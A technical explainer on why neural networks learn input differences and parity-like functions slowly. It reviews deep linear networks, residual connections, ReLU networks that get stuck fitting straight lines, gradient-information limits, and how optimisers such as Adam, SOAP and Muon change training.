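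A finite learning time can still be very long. By their formulas, if the product starts at 0.001 and the target is 1, an infinitely deep network needs about 145 times as many steps as a two-layer one to reach half the target. If the product starts at 0.25, it needs only about 2.8 times as many.

Saxe and colleagues tested this on the MNIST handwritten digits, using linear networks with 2 to 99 layers of weights. They tuned the learning rate separately for each depth. When the starting weights matched the theory's assumptions, the number of training steps levelled off as the networks got deeper, but with ordinary random weights it kept growing.

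This happens because multiplying many random weight matrices together shrinks most directions almost to nothing and greatly enlarges a few. A difference is likely to lie mostly in the directions that shrink. Starting each layer with a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its inputs without stretching them, removed the growth. With about six layers, the choice of starting weights had only a modest effect.

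### Passing a difference through further layers

Once one layer has computed a difference, later layers may only need to pass it on unchanged. This function, called the identity map, can be hard to learn. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) observed that adding layers to an already deep network could raise its training error. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and using the extra ones as identity maps, but training did not find a solution that good.

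The paper suggests that optimisers have difficulty making several nonlinear layers compute the identity. It proposes residual connections, which are shortcuts that add a block's input x to its output F(x). If the block should compute the identity, training only has to push its weights towards zero. In the trained networks, F(x) was generally small, so the identity was a reasonable starting point. That supports the design but doesn't prove why the networks without shortcuts did worse.

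The two-layer calculation shows how large the benefit can be. With a shortcut around the second layer, that layer multiplies by 1 + r instead of v. If r and u both start at zero, the weight in the difference direction is (1 + r)·u, and its growth is

da/dt = √(1 + 4a²)·(s − λa).

The factor in front is never below 1, so the slow start disappears. The network reaches half the target at about 60, slightly sooner than a single layer does. This calculation assumes linear layers, but the shortcuts in the paper go around nonlinear ones.

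### ReLU networks that only learn straight lines

Nonlinear layers can also fail because of where their units bend at the start of training. Holzmüller (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Neural Networks*, studied networks with one input, one hidden layer of ReLU units and one output. Each unit's output has a kink, the point where it changes between zero and a sloping line. A common way of choosing the starting weights sets every unit's constant to zero, so all the kinks start at an input of 0. Training has to move some of them to fit a curve that bends elsewhere.

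One example has six training points: (−3, −1), (−2, 2), (−1, −1), (1, 1), (2, −2) and (3, 1). On each side of zero, the straight line that best fits the three points is y = 0, which leaves a mean squared error of 2. A network with five hidden units could fit all six points exactly. But when Holzmüller trained a network with 16 hidden units for 20,000 passes through the data, it converged to y = 0.

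This happens because all the hidden units contribute to the slopes of the two lines, so tiny changes to each unit's weights can correct the slopes quickly. Once each line fits its side as well as possible, the gradient vanishes and the kinks stop moving before any of them reaches the data.

Holzmüller proves that the chance of escaping falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of hidden units, so a wider network is more likely to get stuck. The proof requires a small learning rate, no data near zero, and best-fit lines that pass through the origin or very close to it. It covers gradient descent on all the data, but SGD behaved similarly in simulations. Changing the scale of the starting weights made the failure unlikely.

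Statisticians call a method inconsistent if its error can stay above the best possible error no matter how much data it gets. The title of a later paper on this result, *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (2020), uses the word in this sense.

This problem does not matter for a plain difference. A network whose input is x1 − x2 can output the difference with a straight line. It can also output the absolute difference, which bends only at zero, where the network's kinks already are. The problem matters only when the correct output bends somewhere else, for example if it stays at zero until the difference exceeds 2.

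### A small solution that SGD didn't find

Gradient descent on a single linear layer, starting from zero, finds the smallest weights that fit the data, measured by their sum of squares. A nonlinear network may not do this. *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019) describes a two-layer ReLU network that had to output the product of six of its d inputs. Each input was either positive or negative, and the product was scaled so that it was always 1 or −1. Training changed only the first layer.

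The researchers could easily construct good weights by using SGD to train a network with 200 hidden units on the six relevant inputs alone, then giving every other input a weight of zero. The resulting network had a mean squared error of at most 0.12, and its squared weights summed to about 94 times the number of inputs. Doubling that sum reduced the error to about 0.01.

When SGD had to find the six inputs itself, it failed, as the table shows. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1.

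| Inputs | Training examples | Largest width tried | Lowest test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.98 |

The researchers also tried many learning rates and L2 penalties. No run reached both a small training error and weights as small as the constructed ones. SGD could learn the function from the six relevant inputs alone, so the difficulty was finding them among the other inputs.

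A product of six inputs is much harder to learn than a difference. It is uncorrelated with each input and with the product of any two to five of them, so even after a network has identified five of the six inputs, a linear combination of those five doesn't reduce its error. When x1 and x2 are independent, x1 − x2 is correlated with each of them, so learning either weight alone reduces the error.

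Another experiment in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* shows how extra layers can help. Each answer was the product of two inputs, plus 0.3 times a product of four such pairs. With 500 training examples, a three-layer network with a residual connection learned some of the second part, while the other methods tested, including ordinary networks with two or three layers, learned none of it. The residual network could first learn the product of two inputs, which reduced the error, and then build the second part from it.

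This worked only if the simple part was large enough. When the simple part was smaller than the complicated part, the complicated part became practically impossible to learn. Similarly, a deep network is more likely to learn a difference as an intermediate step if the difference also helps to predict the answer directly.

### Why gradients contain so little about parity

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a limit on how much a gradient can reveal about the target. Suppose the target is a random member of a family H of functions, any two of which are uncorrelated, and each of which has a mean square of at most 1. Let G² be an upper limit on the average squared size of the gradient of the network's output. Then at any fixed setting of the weights, the variance of the loss gradient across the possible targets is at most

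G²/|H|,

where |H| is the number of functions in the family.

For squared error, the target h affects the gradient only through the average product of h with each derivative of the network's output. The functions in the family are uncorrelated, so for each derivative, the squares of these average products add up over the family to at most the derivative's mean square. Adding up over all the weights gives at most G². Averaged over the |H| targets, the sum of squares is therefore at most G²/|H|.

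There are 2^d parity functions on d bits, one for each subset of the bits, so 30 bits give about a billion. The part of the gradient that depends on the right subset is then typically no more than G/33,000. If single examples give gradients of size about G, it would take on the order of a billion examples to average out enough noise to detect that part. A deeper or wider network doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem holds for any architecture, though G may change.

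Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to compute parity functions of d input bits. It had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, more than enough to represent any such function. Learning slowed as d increased, and at about 30 bits, accuracy stayed at chance throughout training.

The theorem is about finding an unknown parity function in a large family, and it does not imply that every individual parity function is hard to learn. If the designer knows in advance that the parity depends on all the bits, a suitable network can learn it.

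### Recent results on functions that are hard to learn

Flat regions in the loss may explain the failure on parity better than bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* analyses tree tensor networks, which generalise deep linear networks by multiplying signals along the branches of a tree. These networks can represent parity, and for any target they can represent, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is also a global minimum.

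But parity creates saddle points, where the loss is flat even though a downward path exists. A saddle's order is the lowest power of the distance at which the loss can start to fall. At one "halfway learned" solution for parity, the order grows at least in proportion to the number of bits, so with many bits, a small step in even the best direction hardly reduces the loss. In a two-layer linear network, the saddle where all weights are zero has order 2, whatever the number of inputs. A deeper linear network has a flatter saddle there, which is why the times in the table above grow with depth.

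*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) compares what a network needs to represent a parity function with what it needs to learn one. If only k of D inputs matter and those inputs are already known, a network can represent the function with a number of hidden units proportional to k, however large D is. To find those inputs from noisy gradients, it needs many more distinct hidden units or much more precise gradients.

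Under simplifying assumptions, Singh and colleagues find that to learn a parity of k out of D inputs, the number of examples times the number of effectively different hidden units must be around D^(k − 1), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 inputs, this product is about 100 for a parity of two inputs and 10 billion for a parity of six. Training may therefore need a wide network even when a narrow one could compute the parity.

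These results concern families of functions, but Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, proves a similar limit for one fixed function from number theory. The Möbius function is 0 if a whole number is divisible by the square of a prime. Otherwise it is 1 if the number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, it is 1 for 6, −1 for 30 and 0 for 12.

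The network receives either the number's digits in a prime base or its remainders after division by many primes. Pozdnyakov proves that as the input gets longer, the chance that a trained network does noticeably better than always answering 0 falls to zero. This holds for dense networks of any depth and width, as long as the number of training steps and the precision of the gradients grow no faster than a power of the input's length. The proof covers noisy gradient descent with normally distributed starting weights. It doesn't cover transformers that learn their own representation of the digits and train by SGD, though Pozdnyakov expects those to fail too.

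### The first gradient for a difference

With a linear target, by contrast, the first step of gradient descent for a single layer starting from zero is proportional to Σw*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and w* is the vector of correct weights. If no input is an exact linear combination of the others, multiplying this step by the inverse of Σ recovers w*.

In the running example, Σw* is (0.505, 0.49), and the gap of 0.015 between its entries shows that the two weights should differ. Multiplying Σw* by the inverse of Σ gives exactly (1, −0.5). With random examples, the gap is noisy, but averaging about 100 of them is usually enough to tell that it isn't zero.

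Stronger correlation shrinks the gap in proportion to the variance of the difference. This slows training, but the effect is far smaller than the exponential loss of information in parity. The theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also gives only a weak limit here, because with d inputs at most d linear functions can be mutually uncorrelated, so the bound for such a family is at least G²/d.

A hidden ReLU layer keeps this information. Suppose the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, the hidden units have no constant terms, and the network's output starts close to zero. Each hidden unit is active on half the inputs, so the average update to its weights is proportional to ½Σw* times its output weight. The unit therefore gets the same information about the difference as a single layer would, at half the strength.

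### When representable tasks were nearly always learned

A network may almost always learn the tasks it can represent, at least if it can represent little else. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, tested this with arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. They represented each number as a complex number on a circle, so that multiplying two of these complex numbers adds the original numbers.

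The networks had 128 hidden units, each of which raised a weighted sum of the two inputs to a fixed power k. Expanding that power gives products of k inputs, counting repeats. A network with k = 6 can therefore compute a + 5b, which uses a once and b five times, but not a + 4b. More generally, a network with power k can compute ma + nb, for small whole numbers m and n, only if m + n = k, however many hidden units it has.

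Kam and colleagues trained networks with five values of k on 39 tasks, using three random starts for each combination, for a total of 585 runs. They trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, on 40% of the possible pairs and used all of these pairs at every step.

| | Runs | Learned | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network can represent the task | 75 | 74 | 1 |
| Network cannot represent the task | 510 | 0 | 510 |

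The 75 runs cover 25 combinations of task and power, each trained from three starts. Only one run failed, on a + 5b with k = 6. When Kam and colleagues trained that combination for 8,000 steps and limited the size of the gradients, all three starts reached a loss of zero. Higher powers make the loss less evenly curved, so the failure looks like slow optimisation.

We can infer little about ordinary networks from this success rate, because these networks are so unusual. With k = 6, they can compute only combinations of seven basic functions, while there are 9,409 possible pairs of inputs. Thousands of training pairs are more than enough to determine the seven coefficients, so no competing solution fits them equally well, and a network that fits them has almost no way to be wrong on new pairs.

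The tasks didn't include subtraction either. Modulo 97, a − b equals a + 96b, so these networks would need k = 97, which is numerically impractical. In a second experiment, Kam and colleagues let the networks learn how to represent the numbers. At every power and from every starting point, the networks then learned all of the 39 tasks except the product ab. By their analysis, a learned representation would also make a − b representable, but they didn't train a network on subtraction.

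Ordinary ReLU networks behaved differently on the same 39 tasks. They fitted the training pairs every time, but on harder tasks such as a² + b² they took thousands more steps to get new pairs right. This delay, called grokking, can make a network look as though it has only memorised its examples when it would learn the rule with more training.

A narrow extra layer could also make the outcome worse. Kam and colleagues put a linear layer of limited width after the input of a ReLU network and trained it on addition modulo 97. With a width of 1 or 2, the network could not fit even the training pairs. With 4 or 8, it memorised them but still failed on new pairs after 50,000 steps. With 16, it learned the rule about 15,000 steps after fitting the training pairs, and with 128 the delay fell to about 5,000 steps.

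## Do explicit differences and other optimisers remove the problem?

Supplying the difference explicitly can remove some or nearly all of the delay in learning it, depending on the scale of the supplied difference. It also reduces the L2 penalty for representing the difference. Some optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into steps, shorten the delay too. But in a network they can also change which features training finds, and in several recent experiments the faster optimiser generalised worse than SGD.

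### What the extra input does to training

Suppose a linear layer receives x1, x2 and x1 − x2, with weights w1, w2 and w0. Its output is

w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w0·(x1 − x2) = u1·x1 + u2·x2,

where u1 = w1 + w0 and u2 = w2 − w0 are the effective weights. Let g1 and g2 be the gradients for u1 and u2. The gradients for w1 and w2 are then also g1 and g2, and the gradient for w0 is g1 − g2, because raising w0 raises u1 and lowers u2. One step with learning rate η therefore changes u1 by −η(2g1 − g2) and u2 by −η(2g2 − g1).

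Adding the two changes gives −η(g1 + g2), the same as without the extra input. Subtracting them gives −3η(g1 − g2) instead of −η(g1 − g2). So the layer learns three times as fast along the difference direction and at the same speed as before along the common direction, although the extra input doesn't change which functions it can compute. In the running example, the weight on x2 turns negative after 27 steps instead of 81.

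The factor of three depends on the scale of the extra input. If the extra input is c·(x1 − x2), the factor is 1 + 2c². Engineers often standardise every input. The difference in the running example has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so standardising it multiplies it by about 7 and raises the factor to 101.

| Inputs to the layer | Condition number | Steps until the difference error is below 1% (η = 0.5) |
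|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 199 | 919 |
| x1, x2, x1 − x2 | 66 | 305 |
| x1, x2, standardised x1 − x2 | 2 | 7 |

When x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.999, training with their standardised difference as an input still takes only seven steps. Standardising x1 and x2 themselves had no effect in this example, so adding the difference before standardising helps far more than adding it afterwards.

### Faster training or a cheaper difference?

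The extra input also changes the L2 penalty. The weights (1, −1) have squares that add up to 2. With the extra input, the layer can compute the same function with w1 = 1/3, w2 = −1/3 and w0 = 2/3, whose squares add up to 2/3. The penalty for computing the difference therefore falls to a third of what it was, while the penalty for equal weights stays the same.

With the earlier penalty of 0.01, the layer in the running example now keeps 75% of the difference component instead of 50%. Its weights end at about (0.81, −0.31) instead of (0.62, −0.13).

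Supplying x1 − x2 as an input allows the difference to be fitted with smaller weights. This matters even without a penalty on the weights if there are too few examples to determine them, because gradient descent from zero then finds the smallest weights that fit. In the earlier case with 100 inputs and 50 examples, supplying x1 − x2 lowers the expected squared error from 1 to about 0.25, by a standard approximation for large numbers of inputs. This works only if the designer knows which pair matters. Supplying all 4,950 pairwise differences would reduce the weights needed for every difference equally and leave the error near 1.

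Mou and colleagues found a gain of 2.3 points on sentence pairs when they supplied the raw difference as an input. Either faster training or a smaller L2 penalty could explain it. With the extra input, the final layer learned differences three times as fast for any given sentence vectors, and the L2 penalty on a plain difference was a third as large.

A control experiment could separate the two with four versions of a layer that doesn't receive the difference:

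- The ordinary version changes nothing.
- The faster version multiplies the whole gradient, including the penalty's part, by the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). This triples the speed along the difference direction and leaves the minimum where it was.
- The cheaper version takes ordinary steps, but its penalty uses ⅔(w1² + w1·w2 + w2²) in place of w1² + w2². This is 2/3 for the weights (1, −1) and 2 for (1, 1).
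- The combined version makes both changes. If it starts from the same effective weights, it matches the layer with the explicit difference step for step.

For sentence vectors, the same formulas apply to each pair of matching entries. If speed explains the gain, the faster version should match the combined version after the usual number of steps, and the ordinary version should catch up with longer training. If the penalty explains it, the version with the smaller penalty should match the combined version, and the ordinary version should never catch up.

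Each of the four versions would need several random starts and no dropout. All four should also start from the same effective weights, since random weights on an extra difference input would triple the variance of the effective starting weights along the difference direction.

### Newton's method, momentum and Adam

Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. In the running example, the Hessian is the covariance matrix Σ, and a single step from zero lands exactly on (1, −0.5). For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries, so people use methods that need less computation.

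With momentum, steps along the valley floor build up because they point the same way, while steps across the valley tend to cancel. With good settings, the number of steps needed grows with the square root of the condition number (about 14 here) rather than with the condition number itself (199). If each step keeps 90% of the previous one and η is 0.5, the difference error stays below 1% after 91 steps, compared with 919 without momentum.

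Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam's first step depends only on the sign of each weight's gradient, so every weight moves by the full learning rate.

Adam works very well if the target is x1 − x2. At a correlation of 0.99, the negative gradient at zero weights is (0.01, −0.01), so plain gradient descent starts slowly, but Adam's first step points directly towards the solution. A simplified Adam that uses only the signs of the gradient, with steps of 0.01, would reach the solution in 100 steps whether the correlation was 0.99 or 0.999.

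For the target x1 − 0.5·x2, the initial negative gradient is (0.505, 0.49), so both weights rise. After 25 steps, the simplified method reaches (0.25, 0.25), where the gradient's two components have opposite signs, and then follows the difference direction to the answer. The signs differ only while the error in the common direction is below about 0.5% of the error in the difference direction, and the method meets this condition only because a step happens to land in the right place. If the weights had started at (0.005, 0.005), they would have jumped between (0.245, 0.245) and (0.255, 0.255) forever.

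Adam's averaging damps such jumps but causes another delay. With the usual settings, it averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the large early gradients still keep the square root of that average at about 0.14, while the current gradient is about 0.0075. Adam divides the gradient by this square root, so its steps are roughly a twentieth of their full size.

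Scaling each weight's steps separately can't undo the correlation between the inputs. Both inputs in the running example have the same variance, so the best choice is to scale both weights' steps equally, which only changes the learning rate and leaves the condition number at 199. Making one weight's steps four times as large as the other's raises the condition number to about 312.

### Shampoo and SOAP

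To undo the correlation, an optimiser has to use the Hessian's off-diagonal entries. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that these entries measure how changing one weight affects the gradient of another. In the running example the entry is 0.99, so raising w1 by 0.1 changes the gradient for w2 by 0.099.

Shampoo estimates such interactions from past gradients. Let G be the gradient of a layer's weight matrix, with one row per output and one column per input. Shampoo keeps running totals or averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, then multiplies the gradient on the left by an inverse root of the first and on the right by an inverse root of the second. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, these two matrices hold two million numbers, compared with a trillion for the full Hessian.

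SOAP runs Adam with the eigenvectors of Shampoo's tables as its axes. According to *OmniOpt* (2026), it recomputes these axes once every several steps, and that interval is the only setting it adds to AdamW's.

Adam lacked this change of axes. In the running example, the new axes approach the common and difference directions once the tables have averaged enough random batches. Along those axes, the sign-only method with steps of 0.01 takes about 35 steps to learn the common part and 106 to learn the difference part, whatever the correlation. The weight on x2 stays at zero until the common part is right, then falls to −0.5.

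SOAP's correction is less complete when the answers are noisy. If this noise dominates the gradients, the gradients' typical size along each axis is proportional to the square root of that axis's eigenvalue. SOAP divides by that size, which reduces the condition number from 199 to about 14, not to 1.

SOAP's benefit varies by task. *Enhancing neural network extrapolation in thermo-fluid systems using steady-state solutions* (2026) cites the original SOAP experiments, in which SOAP needed fewer steps and less time than AdamW or Shampoo. But when *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) compared the three optimisers on adding colour to images, SOAP only matched AdamW, and Shampoo improved quickly before levelling off at a higher loss.

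### Muon

Muon treats a layer's gradient as a matrix too. Any matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each of which pairs an input direction with an output direction and has a strength called its singular value. Muon sets every nonzero singular value of its update to about 1, so that weak patterns change as fast as strong ones. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon.

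Suppose a layer with two outputs has to compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 from the inputs of the running example. If the weights start at zero, the rows of the negative gradient are (1.99, 1.99) and (0.01, −0.01). Muon turns these rows into about (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so the layer learns the difference as fast as the sum.

With a single output, the gradient has one row and one singular value, so Muon changes the length of the step but not its direction. In the running example, it still starts by raising both weights. Muon would also do little for the final layer in the experiment on sentence pairs. That layer has 600 inputs but only three outputs, whose gradients always add up to zero, so Muon could equalise at most two patterns at each step.

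Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, derive how a linear layer's weights change during training under a simplified Muon without momentum. If the inputs' covariance and their covariance with the targets share the same directions, every component of the weights grows at the same rate until it reaches its correct value, whereas under gradient descent the components grow at different rates. Both methods end at the same weights, so their results differ only if training stops early.

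### Do these optimisers change which features a network learns?

When the loss is convex with a single minimum, the optimiser affects only how fast training reaches it. Pascanu and colleagues point out that a network's loss has many minima and different optimisers can reach different ones.

Even a linear classifier can have this problem if many different settings of its weights fit the data. In the earlier example, where the rival input r was ten times as large as the difference, the difference supplied about 1% of the output under gradient descent. A method that uses only the sign of the gradient raises both weights equally, so the difference supplies about 9%, which is still too little to correct the answer when r is wrong.

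Gradient descent tends towards the solution that separates the classes with the smallest sum of squared weights, while Adam tends to keep the largest single weight small. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result for Adam to a broad class of networks, and proves that Muon favours solutions that are small by a different measure, based on the largest singular value of each layer's weights.

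In experiments, networks trained with Adam often rely less on an easy but misleading feature than networks trained with SGD. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva and colleagues trained a two-layer network to separate the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2, with a red patch on one class and a green patch on the other. When they swapped the colours at test time, the network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of images correctly, and the one trained with Adam classified 86% correctly. The SGD network's predictions also matched those of a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

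Vasudeva and colleagues found that Muon had a similar advantage over SGD, but not a consistent one over Adam. On a version of the coloured digits in which colour matched the label 99% of the time, Muon improved sooner on the exceptions. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words often signal a contradiction, Muon did better than SGD on the worst group of examples but slightly worse than Adam.

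Dragutinović and colleagues found cases where SGD did better than Muon. They trained networks on digit images, each marked with a pixel whose position indicated the label, then tested them on images without the pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because it learned the stronger feature first, which was the digit. Once the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, Muon did better because it learned both features at once.

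Their other negative results are about finding a common rule. In one task, seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output all represented the same four numbers, and the training data covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. A linear network trained with SGD also got the other 35 pairings right. With simplified Muon, the network fitted the training data just as well but failed on the unseen pairings.

They also trained a small Transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed skips, which amounts to adding or subtracting a constant modulo 8. They trained it on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on −2. With SGD, the network learned to subtract 2 almost as well as it had learned to add 2. With Muon it did poorly, and with Adam and AdamW it also seemed not to generalise to −2. The contrast between SGD and Muon remained when they held out −1 instead, or used three or four attention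 heads per layer rather than two.

These networks are tiny, and Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train very large models stably with SGD. None of the experiments measures how well a network learns x1 − x2. A preference for simple functions should favour a plain difference over competing nonlinear features. An optimiser that learns all features at once loses some of that advantage, but it should help when the competing feature is a larger linear input.

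Studies of related optimisers can also report opposite effects relative to SGD. Without its running averages, Shampoo takes the same steps as simplified Muon. In the task with 49 pairings, the hidden layer's weights spread over more directions with simplified Muon than with SGD. But when Pascanu and colleagues trained networks on three successive digit tasks, the networks trained with Shampoo used fewer directions in their internal representations than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and forgot less of the earlier tasks. The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to predict what an optimiser will do on a new task.

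### Weights that start or stay close to a difference

Another remedy is to train with a prior that favours opposite weights. Kopparti and Weyde (2020), in *Weight Priors for Learning Identity Relations*, used one for testing whether two binary vectors are equal. For each pair of matching entries, they set target weights of 1 and −1 for one hidden ReLU unit and −1 and 1 for another. The target for all other first-layer weights was zero. They then added a penalty for each weight's distance from its target. These weights could still change to fit the data, unlike the fixed differential rectifier units in their earlier work.

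| Length of vectors | Plain network | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 100% |
| 10 | 51% | 100% |
| 30 | 50% | 100% |

These figures are for Adam. With SGD and a penalty strength of 1, accuracy on vectors of length 3 was between 96% and 98%, and a stronger penalty raised it to 100%.

Good starting weights alone were not enough. In *Relational Weight Priors in Neural Networks for Abstract Pattern Learning*, Kopparti and Weyde (2021) trained networks to recognise patterns such as ABA in triples of letters, then tested them on letters absent from training. Networks that started from the paired weights but trained without the penalty reached 60% to 65% accuracy, compared with 51% to 56% for other starting weights. Networks trained with the penalty reached 100%, even from ordinary random weights, though training then took about 60 passes through the data instead of 30.

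The perfect score on new letters is puzzling. Each letter had its own input, so the hidden units that compare an unseen letter should have stayed close to zero throughout training. Training would then have provided almost no information about how the next layer should weight those units, and the penalty doesn't apply to that layer. The result on binary vectors doesn't have this problem, because training uses every unit.

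On more realistic tasks the gains were small. When an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, predicted the next word from the previous ten, its perplexity (a measure of error) fell from 160.4 to 159.2. On judging whether two graphs were similar, the penalised network had an error rate of 2.28%, compared with 2.46% for measuring the distance between the graphs, a gap of less than one pair in a test set of 200.

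### When the built-in relation is wrong

A penalty that pulls weights towards (1, −1) helps only when the right weights are close to those values. With a strength of 0.01, it would move the minimum in the running example to about (1.12, −0.63), which is much closer to (1, −0.5) than the ordinary penalty gets. But if the target were x1 + 0.5·x2, the same penalty would give (1.37, 0.12), while the ordinary penalty would get closer, with (0.87, 0.62). The error would barely raise the training loss, because the inputs hardly vary in the difference direction, but for the input (2, 0) the layer would output 2.74 instead of 2.

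In the 2020 experiments, Kopparti and Weyde also trained networks on a task that depended on whether certain bits were zero and required no comparison. Accuracy stayed perfect up to a penalty strength of 10 and began to fall at 30. The equality task needed a strength of only about 3, so strengths from about 3 to 10 suited both tasks. Word and character prediction got worse above 3.

Fixed comparison units did no harm in their 2019 tests, but on parity they raised accuracy from 51% to only 62%.

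An explicit difference input can increase error when it is irrelevant to the target and the data are noisy. Suppose the target depends only on x1 + x2, and the layer is trained on 20 examples whose answers contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Any weight the layer learns along the difference direction comes from fitting noise, and the extra input makes it fit that noise three times as fast. After 50 steps at η = 0.5, the expected squared error in that direction is about 0.35 with the explicit difference and 0.06 without it.
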